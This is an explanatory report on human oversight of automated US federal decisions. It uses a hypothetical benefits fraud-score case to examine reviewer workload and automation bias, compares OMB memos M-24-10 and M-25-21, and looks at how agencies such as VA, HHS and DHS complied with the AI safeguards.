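# Human oversight of automated government decisions and the training of human reviewers

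## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated government decision?

Human oversight of automated government decisions means giving people the job of checking what software concludes about a citizen or a company, and the power to change it. An "automated decision" is any decision about a person or organisation that software makes, or for which it supplies a score, a flag or a recommendation. The definition needs to be this wide because an official usually has the last word, at least on paper. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world, and observed that public bodies typically already keep a human in charge of the final decision, especially when the stakes are high.

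Three US federal institutions appear often in this report. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda on how agencies may use AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the coverage. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and the states run it under federal rules and partly with federal money. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces.

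### One claim, from form to appeal

In a hypothetical case, Dana Ruiz works part-time in a warehouse and applies to a federal agency for a monthly income-support payment. She declares wages of $1,100 a month. The agency's software pulls employers' wage records and finds $2,200 under her name, because the warehouse's payroll office entered one month's pay twice. The software uses that gap and a few other facts about the claim to calculate a fraud score, which is 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

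The score has no effect by itself. Months ago, somebody at the agency decided that claims scoring 75 or more should be flagged; that figure is the threshold. The flag puts Dana's claim in a queue for a reviewer, the person who examines the system's output in a particular case and can accept or change it. The reviewer could phone the warehouse, ask Dana for her pay slips, or refuse the claim based on the flag alone. If the reviewer refuses the claim, Dana receives a notice with the reason and a deadline for appealing. If she appeals, an adjudicator who had no part in the refusal looks at the evidence again.

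The system marked Dana's honest claim as fraud. A wrongly flagged case like this is called a false positive. If the reviewer had called the payroll office and released the money, that decision to depart from the system's output would have been an override.

The proportion of flags that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that really have the feature sought. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a month and 1% of them are fraudulent. The software catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950 people. Reviewers then face 5,850 flags, about 85% of which are mistakes. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so only a third would be mistakes. The agency could raise the threshold to 90 and spare many honest claimants, but more fraud would get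 through. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, makes the general point that a system tuned to catch more true cases will typically raise more false alarms.

The number of reviewers also determines how much time each claimant gets. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day for twenty days have about 14 minutes per flag. Five reviewers have seven minutes, and reaching a payroll office can easily take longer. Nominal review is sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" on Dana's file with seven minutes and no access to payroll records is doing nominal review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment, and wants agencies to ensure reviewers can use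 their override rights in practice. One practical remedy is a maximum workload for each operator on each shift, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that polices how EU institutions handle personal data, includes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

Reviewers with more time could still show automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to overlook problems it did not flag, despite evidence to the contrary. For example, a reviewer might see $1,100 on Dana's pay slips but refuse her anyway because the score is 82. Psychologists call this a commission error. Green distinguishes it from an omission error, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared, such as when a reviewer approves a forged claim that the software did not flag. Experiments have found automation bias in both experts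 and novices.

### Where a person can stand

In Dana's case, the reviewer must act before the software's output takes effect. This is what "a human in the loop" means in the strict sense, but the term is also used more loosely. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision, including people who have no real chance of doing the job well, on the grounds that lawmakers keep giving such people the job.

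In a second form of oversight, usually called "on the loop", a supervisor watches hundreds of claims move through the system and steps in when something looks wrong. The supervisor can see patterns that someone reviewing single files will miss. If the warehouse's payroll error hit two hundred workers, two hundred flags from one employer would appear on the same screen in the same week. But a fraud ring could produce the same pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of monitoring, which needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. The supervisor also needs the power to act. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal.

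People can also check decisions afterwards. An auditor might review a sample of the month's decisions; the checklist gives 10% as an example and calls for different types of outcome in the sample. An auditor who checks only refused claims will find people like Dana but not the frauds that the software missed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that such review can only shape future decisions, because the decisions under review have already taken effect. The paper's test is whether a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect, however much time has passed. A supervisor who checks a batch of refusals held overnight is therefore still overseeing live decisions.

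The last place is the appeal. After the money fails to arrive, Dana must notice the mistake, understand the letter, gather pay slips and meet the deadline. Green objects that a right to human review after the event puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, that many people lack the means or knowledge to use it, and that the remedy can be slow.

These positions usually belong to different people with different powers, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. The reviewer is responsible for one file. The official accountable for the system chooses the threshold, decides whether the software is fit for use and can switch it off, but will probably never hear of Dana. The appeal adjudicator can give Dana her money but ordinarily has no say over the threshold. An agency could therefore reverse wrongful refusals on appeal one at a time for years while the software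 kept flagging 4,950 honest people a month.

Baum and Laux give a further reason to keep the jobs apart. They argue that a reviewer whose click the process needs becomes part of that process, and may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. Where nobody else can realistically do the real-time checking, they would add an independent overseer at a higher level, who looks at patterns across cases or at compliance with the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a similar layering, based on the trade-offs between types of review. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Reviewing overall performance copes with volume but catches individual harm late. The book therefore recommends reserving case-by-case approval for decisions that are above a certain value or affect vulnerable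 groups.

### Recommending, and deciding unless stopped

Two agencies could both truthfully say that a reviewer can block any refusal, but run very different systems. In the first, the software recommends refusing Dana and nothing happens until the reviewer signs. In the second, the refusal letter goes out on the fifth day unless the reviewer stops it. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. On an older engineering scale of automation, they are adjacent levels, five and six, and Baum and Laux think this hides a difference in kind.

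The gate and the switch have different results when the reviewer doesn't act. If the reviewer is ill for a week, Dana is left waiting under the gate, with neither money nor a refusal she could appeal. Under the switch, the agency automatically refuses her claim. Backlogs, staff cuts and holidays have the same effect, so under a switch the software's error becomes the agency's decision by default. An agency could instead pay every flagged claim unless a reviewer objects within five days. The same neglect would then cost the treasury money rather than Dana.

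Gates are not always safer, because a person who must approve every decision but never really considers any of them meets the definition of a gate without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. They see the contrast in European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a perfunctory human sign-off can satisfy that wording. The EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems effectively. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 took the "solely" approach and only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined it precisely, but between them they suggested that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

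A recommendation can also become a decision in practice without any change to the rules. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an earlier EDPS paper, reports that they frequently followed the tool. The paper advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as fully automatic and build the oversight it would then need. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

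The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the software's output, helps detect the problem only if someone knows roughly how often the software is wrong. In Dana's agency, where about 85% of flags are false, reviewers who overrode 3% of them would be failing badly, but the same rate might be about right for software that erred in 3% of its flags. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be in production. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out the software in Dana's agency, although a flag that only prompts a phone call does much less damage than one that stops a payment.

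### Why put a person there

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human in the loop, including slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Four matter most for someone in Dana's position, and they imply conflicting designs for the job.

The most obvious purpose of oversight is to catch errors. To do this, the reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the software, such as the pay slips, and it might also help to read the file before seeing the score. The reviewer can do all of this without speaking to Dana.

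Weighing individual circumstances is a different task, because the data may be correct. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Suppose Dana really had earned $2,200, in a single month of overtime worked to pay for a funeral. A reviewer could help her only with the discretion to depart from the usual result. Green describes the conflict front-line officials face between treating everyone equally by following rules and responding to the particular case. Any exception made for one claimant may be unfair to the next, whose reviewer was less sympathetic.

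Overseeing a decision can also mean answering for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can legitimately bear responsibility if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame and shields the technology and the people who built or bought it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating. For Dana's claim, responsibility seems to lie less with the reviewer, who had 14 minutes, than with the official who chose the threshold and the staffing level.

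The fourth reason is respect for the person affected. The strong form of this argument is that using software to decide something important about people reduces them to their data, however accurate the outcome. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called that view "neo-Luddite". The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that human involvement matters because of what the human does, such as hearing the claimant's side, giving reasons and making it possible to contest the decision. By that standard, a reviewer who silently corrects Dana's file gets her the money without giving her a say. A hearing would give her one, but it would take far longer than 14 minutes. With 5,850 flags a month, the agency could not offer everyone a hearing without many more staff or far fewer flags.

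An agency must decide which of these jobs it wants reviewers to do before it can tell whether they are doing it. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to show that something has been done about the risks. On fraud detection, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in January 2026 that agencies need solid data and a human in the loop to ensure that the data are reliable and that staff apply the technology appropriately. A reviewer who cannot see the payroll records behind Dana's score cannot ensure that the data are reliable.

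## What human oversight do federal rules require, and have agencies provided it?

On 28 March 2024 a White House fact sheet, *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions*, gave examples of the human oversight that agencies could ensure for patients and benefit claimants by adopting a new set of safeguards. When AI supported critical diagnostic decisions in federal healthcare, a person would oversee the process and verify the tool's results. When AI detected fraud in government services, people would oversee the "impactful decisions", and anyone harmed could seek a remedy.

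The safeguards themselves, issued the same day in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, were looser. The memorandum required each agency to review its riskier uses of AI and identify the decisions in which the software could not act without additional human oversight. None of its minimum practices required anyone to verify a diagnosis, so a hospital system might have included every AI-assisted diagnosis among those decisions, or only a few.

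On 3 April 2025, under President Trump, OMB rescinded M-24-10 after about a year and issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. OMB appears not to have amended M-25-21 by early December 2026. OMB's later memo on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers agencies back to M-25-21.

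### What OMB kept, loosened and dropped

M-24-10 had two categories of risky AI, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", and reserved some protections for people affected by rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI. Much else stayed the same, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests, but the wording of individual safeguards changed in ways that matter to people whose claims are under review.

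| Safeguard | OMB, 2024 (M-24-10) | OMB, 2025 (M-25-21) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies identify the decisions in which AI may not act without additional oversight, intervention and accountability | Agencies ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Kept, but loosened |
| Fail-safe | Mandatory where a person cannot practicably step in at once | Mandatory "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" | Loosened |
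| Human review of the system as a whole | At least yearly and after significant changes, with a reviewing authority outside development and operation | Periodic, "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Public notice | Plain-language inventory entry, plus notice to people who use the service and are likely to feel the effects | The public inventory remains, without the duty to notify | Mostly dropped |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Agencies tell the person concerned and explain any right to appeal | None | Dropped |
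| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | None, apart from pilots where possible | Dropped |
| Human review on appeal | Timely human consideration where practicable, and some other form of human oversight where no appeal is possible | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Kept, without the fallback |

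M-24-10 required an agency to work out which decisions needed a person, and an inspector could ask to see its conclusions and challenge them. M-25-21 instead calls for "suitable" oversight, which leaves less to inspect. An agency might decide that a monthly look at summary statistics is suitable for a fraud score like Dana's, and nothing in M-25-21 clearly rules that out. Neither memo sets a minimum time per case or lists the evidence a reviewer must see, although the word "intervention" implies some power to change the result.

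OMB's 2024 clause called for a fail-safe when a person could not act quickly enough, and its example was a safety mechanism that must trigger immediately to prevent harm. The 2025 clause covers high-impact systems more generally, but an agency can now argue that a fail-safe doesn't fit its existing practices. OMB doesn't define what a fail-safe would be in a benefits office. In Dana's agency, it might be a rule that a flag lapses after five days without review and the payment goes out.

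Dana's most serious loss is probably notice. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of benefits or "deeming a transaction fraudulent". Agencies could delay the notice during an active law enforcement investigation. Under M-25-21 Dana might still receive a refusal letter, because other law usually requires one, but the letter needn't mention software. She could then spend her appeal arguing about her wages without learning that a score existed.

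Losing the opt-out matters less in her case, because M-24-10 never gave it to people an agency was checking for fraud. It matters more in healthcare and ordinary benefit applications, where a person could previously have asked for a human alternative. M-24-10 also required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, which bears on the White House's promise about disparities in healthcare. The 2025 memo calls for agencies to describe any data about legally protected groups and plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination, but it has no equivalent test. Both memos also require training for the people who operate the systems, and a later section compares those clauses.

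### Which systems the rules reach

These safeguards apply only after an agency decides that a use is high-impact. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to insurance, credit or critical government services. M-24-10 used nearly the same test.

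OMB presumes that some purposes meet it. In healthcare, these are the medically relevant functions of medical devices, the diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment of patients, the allocation of care under public insurance, and the control of health insurance costs. For benefits, they are applications for critical services, decisions on continued eligibility, penalties, and the detection of actual or attempted fraud against government services. Dana's score falls under fraud detection.

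An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment of that system. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" sends the chief AI officer written documentation, which OMB can ask to see, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. The wording makes rebuttal even easier, because the list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, the presumption covers only whether the effect on a person is significant, so the agency still decides how much the decision depends on the software.

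The memo covers AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so it generally does not cover decisions that a state Medicaid office or a private Medicare Advantage insurer makes for itself. Different rules apply to those. Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency tracks the certification centrally. To qualify for the exemption, the agency must also let people opt in or out when possible and still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 had no comparable exemption for AI in real-world use.

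A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate that decision, must certify each waiver again every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB kept almost all of these waiver rules from 2024. *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), the White House's account of the 2025 changes, describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", a role in tension with deciding when safety rules apply. That tension predates the 2025 changes, because the 2024 memo also told the officers to advocate for AI.

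If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance.

### A score among other evidence

Dana's reviewer sees her application and the wage records as well as the score of 82, so her agency could argue that the score is one input among several and not a principal basis for any decision or action. OMB's wording partly weakens that argument. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows for more than one, and "decisions or actions", which covers holding Dana's payment while someone looks at her file. The software picked her out of 100,000 claimants, and the agency would have paid her without the flag. The score therefore seems to be a principal basis for the delay, whether or not it is one for the refusal.

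OMB states that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in one of the categories presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, if the decision doesn't really rest on the AI's output.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal workforce, gave agencies a more permissive reading. Its memo covers only recruitment, which is also on OMB's list of categories presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work, the output "generally does not serve as a principal basis" for the decision. OPM added that the independent review exempts a system because it gives the decision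 its own justification, and that oversight alone is not enough. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

Read literally, OPM's standard is demanding. A reviewer with 14 minutes and no payroll records can't independently review the data behind Dana's score. But the agency itself judges whether its reviewers meet the standard, and once it decides that they do, the minimum practices no longer apply. Those practices include the testing, monitoring and training that might have shown that the reviewers were rubber-stamping. An agency could therefore exempt a system from these practices by assuming that its human review works, and the memo would not require it to check.

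Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed OPM's clear instructions but worried that a tool could summarise and recommend job candidates without any of the minimum practices. Many agencies had already reasoned like OPM. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that, in the government's combined list of AI uses for 2025, agencies placed 110 in a new class, presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

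Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would bring in many minor tools. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on this kind of distinction for ELITE, a system that helps deportation officers extract information from records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* quotes the department's reasoning that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data". Standardizing addresses is clerical work, but an address can determine which home an officer visits. In January 2026, DHS had 46 uses that were presumed high-impact but excluded, and 51 that it accepted as high-impact. Just Security, a law and policy site, had already complained about DHS's narrow reading under the 2024 memo.

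### A rule that a person wrote

Suppose Dana's agency replaces the score with one written rule to hold any claim where employers' records exceed declared wages by more than $500. The payroll office's double entry would still stop Dana's money. But M-25-21's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so the memo would not require the agency to test the rule, train its reviewers or offer Dana a human review. M-24-10 had the same exclusion.

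OMB says no system is too simple to count as AI. The definition covers a formula with only three weights if a computer learned them from past cases, but it excludes a system of handwritten rules, even if there are a thousand of them. Mixed systems are probably covered too, because the memo applies to any function that "implements or is reliant on AI". An official's rule to hold every claim with a learned score of 75 or more would therefore count.

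Federal AI policy covers automated decisions at Dana's agency if a learned model makes them, but not if a written rule does. One argument for this exclusion is that people can read a rule, see why it stopped a claim and argue that it is unfair, which is much harder with a learned score. That helps Dana only if somebody tells her the rule. The exclusion also gives agencies a reason to replace a tested model with a cruder rule that makes more mistakes, since they could then avoid the minimum practices.

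### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The main evidence on compliance is the inventory of AI uses that most agencies must publish every year. The combined inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 uses, and Government Executive (2026) put the number of high-impact ones at 445, or about 12%. The year before, agencies labelled roughly 16% of their uses rights- or safety-impacting. These figures may be inaccurate. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies report on themselves and some offices are unsure what to include.

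Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA had the most to do and reported doing it. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirement no longer applied to them. The completed fields record what VA reported about its safeguards but can't show whether clinicians check the tools. Friedler was disappointed that VA's 2025 inventory gave less detail than the 2024 version on how it protected veterans.

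The Energy Department instead relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements. Neither change is obviously an abuse, and the original labels may have been wrong. Energy's two uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and a general office assistant seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But because the agencies changed the labels in the month of the deadline and published little explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether they were correcting mistakes or avoiding the requirements.

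Smaller inventories had gaps too. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The State Department listed two high-impact uses without information about an appeal process. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the standards, as M-25-21 requires.

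Transportation, Commerce, Justice, DHS, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. The memo gave them a year's notice, but most of its practices date from March 2024, so they had two years to prepare for those. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept the government shutdowns as an excuse, telling FedScoop that "people knew this deadline was coming up".

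Very few agencies used waivers. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 compliance plans. Most described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed having granted one. By April 2026, Energy had a waiver in place for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though it did not class the tool as high-impact. Waivers were far fewer than the 110 rebutted presumptions, which makes sense because a waiver takes more paperwork and a more senior official. An agency that wanted to avoid a safeguard would have little reason to ask for a waiver, so the near absence of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are following the rules.

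### What HHS has published

The missing HHS update matters because HHS is the parent department of CMS, which runs Medicare. HHS's 2025 inventory had nearly 450 entries, but only two were listed as high-impact, neither yet deployed, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* High-impact uses made up 59% of entries at VA, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at DHS. HHS presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. None of the four uses it labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 kept a comparable label.

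One of the four involved reports about the safety of children who had left the care of the Office of Refugee Resettlement. The office received hundreds of these reports a day and had too few staff to keep up. In 2024 HHS described a tool that would recommend which reports to handle first. The closest entry for 2025 describes software that extracts facts from the reports and checks that the reports are complete, but doesn't mention prioritizing them. HHS concluded that this software's output isn't a principal basis for a decision. The new label is defensible if the tool no longer ranks reports, but much harder to defend if it still affects which child's case a worker opens first. HHS's published reason is too short to show which is true.

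The scholarship tool is a clearer problem. HHS plans to have generative AI read applicants' essays for a nursing scholarship and "do the first cut at scoring". It did not list this use even as presumed high-impact, although the score could help decide who receives federal money for their education. The tool was still in development, so HHS had time to reconsider. By contrast, CMS accepted the label for an identity-checking system that would "make the adjudication decision" using business rules, but did not explain in the entry what the decision is. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about any of this.

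HHS has continued to publish other material about AI, including a department-wide strategy in December 2025 that committed it to following M-25-21. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, found that the data HHS released did not make clear how the department would monitor tools for harm, handle appeals or use feedback. It is unclear whether HHS has since posted the missing compliance update.

HHS's most recent publication concerns requests under the Freedom of Information Act, through which the public can obtain government records. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 on a pilot in which software proposes what to black out before release. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* states that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. ("SI" is "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) In one test the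 software applied 148,813 redactions to 13,089 pages in about eight hours. An analyst who spent two seconds on each redaction would need about 83 hours to approve them all. Elsewhere HHS describes the results "in the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people read only part of the output in that test. Blacking out names is very different from refusing someone care, but the same arithmetic would apply to any reviewer who has to approve every output of a very fast system.

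### Labels, waivers and staff since April

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late, and filled in most of the missing entries about safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted the safeguards it previously reported. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had also moved a licence plate tracking tool back to "pilot" without explanation and deleted its safeguard entries, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. A pilot could qualify for the exemption if it was limited in scale and duration, but relabelling an operational tool does not meet that condition. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits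 of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal standards.

The September case is closer to Dana's. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), the agency's internal watchdog, examined a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), SBA managers did not consider the use high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list includes detecting fraud against government services. SBA had left the pilot out of its inventory, had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. In April SBA had been among the agencies reporting no high-impact uses, and the inspector general's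 findings suggest that such a report may mean only that the agency has not looked for them properly.

DHS has also given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses, under a directive that took effect in September 2026. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. However, a waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy. If DHS follows that requirement, the conditions in M-25-21 still apply whenever the officer waives one of OMB's minimum practices, and the officer gains freedom only over the department's own additional rules. Those rules include important limits,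 such as a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance.

A shortage of staff also puts pressure on oversight. At a conference on 21 October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because, after staffing and contract cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. He would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous network monitoring. Ajay Phogat, a CBP adviser at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, for which the adult remains responsible.

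Rojas works in IT security, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a plan for food assistance or farm loans. But staff are short elsewhere too. FedScoop found that some AI uses at HHS were meant to cover for missing staff, a problem that Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called "maybe of their own making". M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to employ a set number of reviewers. An agency that can't staff suitable oversight of a high-impact system is supposed to stop using the system or justify a waiver. It could also convince itself that the system isn't high-impact, or keep one reviewer and let the queue grow, which would be very hard to detect from an inventory.

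### Whether an affected person can enforce the memo

OMB memorandum M-25-21 is an instruction from the president's budget office to the rest of the executive branch. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue it, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories, so agencies are obliged to follow it. OMB can demand their documentation or hold accountability reviews, but the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps using its AI. In practice, pressure to comply has come from inspectors general, GAO, Congress and reporters who compare successive versions of the inventories. A president can also replace the whole policy without Congress's approval, as happened in 2025.

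Dana has a weaker position than any of them. OMB states in a footnote that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and it used the same words in 2024. She probably couldn't win a case by showing that her agency skipped an impact assessment or gave its reviewers no training. She would have to rely on other law, such as the appeal rights in the benefit programme's own statute, the constitutional guarantee of due process, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside arbitrary agency decisions. In such a case, the agency's breach of the memo might help her show that it had been careless.

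This matters most where people had no way to appeal before the agency began using AI. M-25-21 lets agencies extend an existing appeal process to cover AI, which suits benefits and insurance, where such processes are common. In May 2025, ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. FedScoop reported that, as of January 2026, ICE had not established a fail-safe or a way for someone to contest a result, although it had labelled the app high-impact. Under the memo, ICE had until April to fix this or stop using the app. Someone the app misidentified in the meantime could not have used the memo to demand a fail-safe or a way to contest the result.

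## Who checks AI used in diagnosis at federal hospitals?

The main check on AI in a federal hospital is the clinician who uses it, and most of the evidence on how well that works comes from VA. VA reports more high-impact AI than any other agency. Military Times counted 215 high-impact uses among the 367 entries in VA's 2025 inventory. According to MeriTalk, VA had deployed 138 of these entries, was piloting 21, was developing or buying 136, and had retired 72. The 90 deployed high-impact uses that VA documented for the April deadline are therefore about two-thirds of all the uses it has deployed.

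### A green box on the screen

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. VA hospitals use GI Genius, a Medtronic device that analyses the video as it plays. When it detects a possible polyp, it draws a green box around the spot and makes a sound, a VA physician told Becker's ASC when the first VA hospital installed one. The endoscopist then looks more closely and either ignores the alert or removes the tissue and sends it to a laboratory.

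The software can't remove anything, so this is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The endoscopist is also much better placed than the reviewer of Dana's claim, because the evidence is on the same screen and doesn't come from the software. The laboratory later reports whether the removed tissue was an adenoma, so the doctor finds out about false alarms. But a polyp that both the software and the doctor miss never reaches the laboratory, and the mistake may be discovered years later, when the patient has cancer.

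VA also uses AI to help review breast examinations. Mammography software typically marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and gives the examination a risk score, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologist also sees the whole image, but fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so a tumour the software misses is easy to overlook among the many normal images.

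A third tool, Ambient AI Scribe, was still a pilot when VA's inspector general reviewed it. It drafts a note for the patient's record from the conversation at an appointment. The clinician must then correct the draft from memory, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

VA's inventory records whether each deployed high-impact system has undergone testing, an impact assessment and an independent review, and whether it has monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. Military Times reports that VA acknowledges in several healthcare entries that uncorrected wrong outputs could affect care, and says that training and oversight reduce the risk. Some entries include test results, while others give only basic descriptions. GAO officials told Military Times that a central principle of oversight is "Show me, don't just tell me." In September 2025, GAO (2025) told Congress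 that VA had not yet updated the inventory as GAO had recommended, but VA has since published a new one.

VA collects much better information about colonoscopy than the inventory requires. It has a dashboard showing how often each endoscopist finds adenomas, according to a trial registry entry on MedPath. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE), summarising a talk on VA's programme, says that VA records the use of AI in the software that documents each procedure and monitors later cancers. A supervisor could use those records to see whether a doctor's results changed after the device arrived.

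### Chat tools doing the scribe's job

VA also gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work involving patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January 2026, VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned of a potential risk to patients from these tools, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals.) OIG published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

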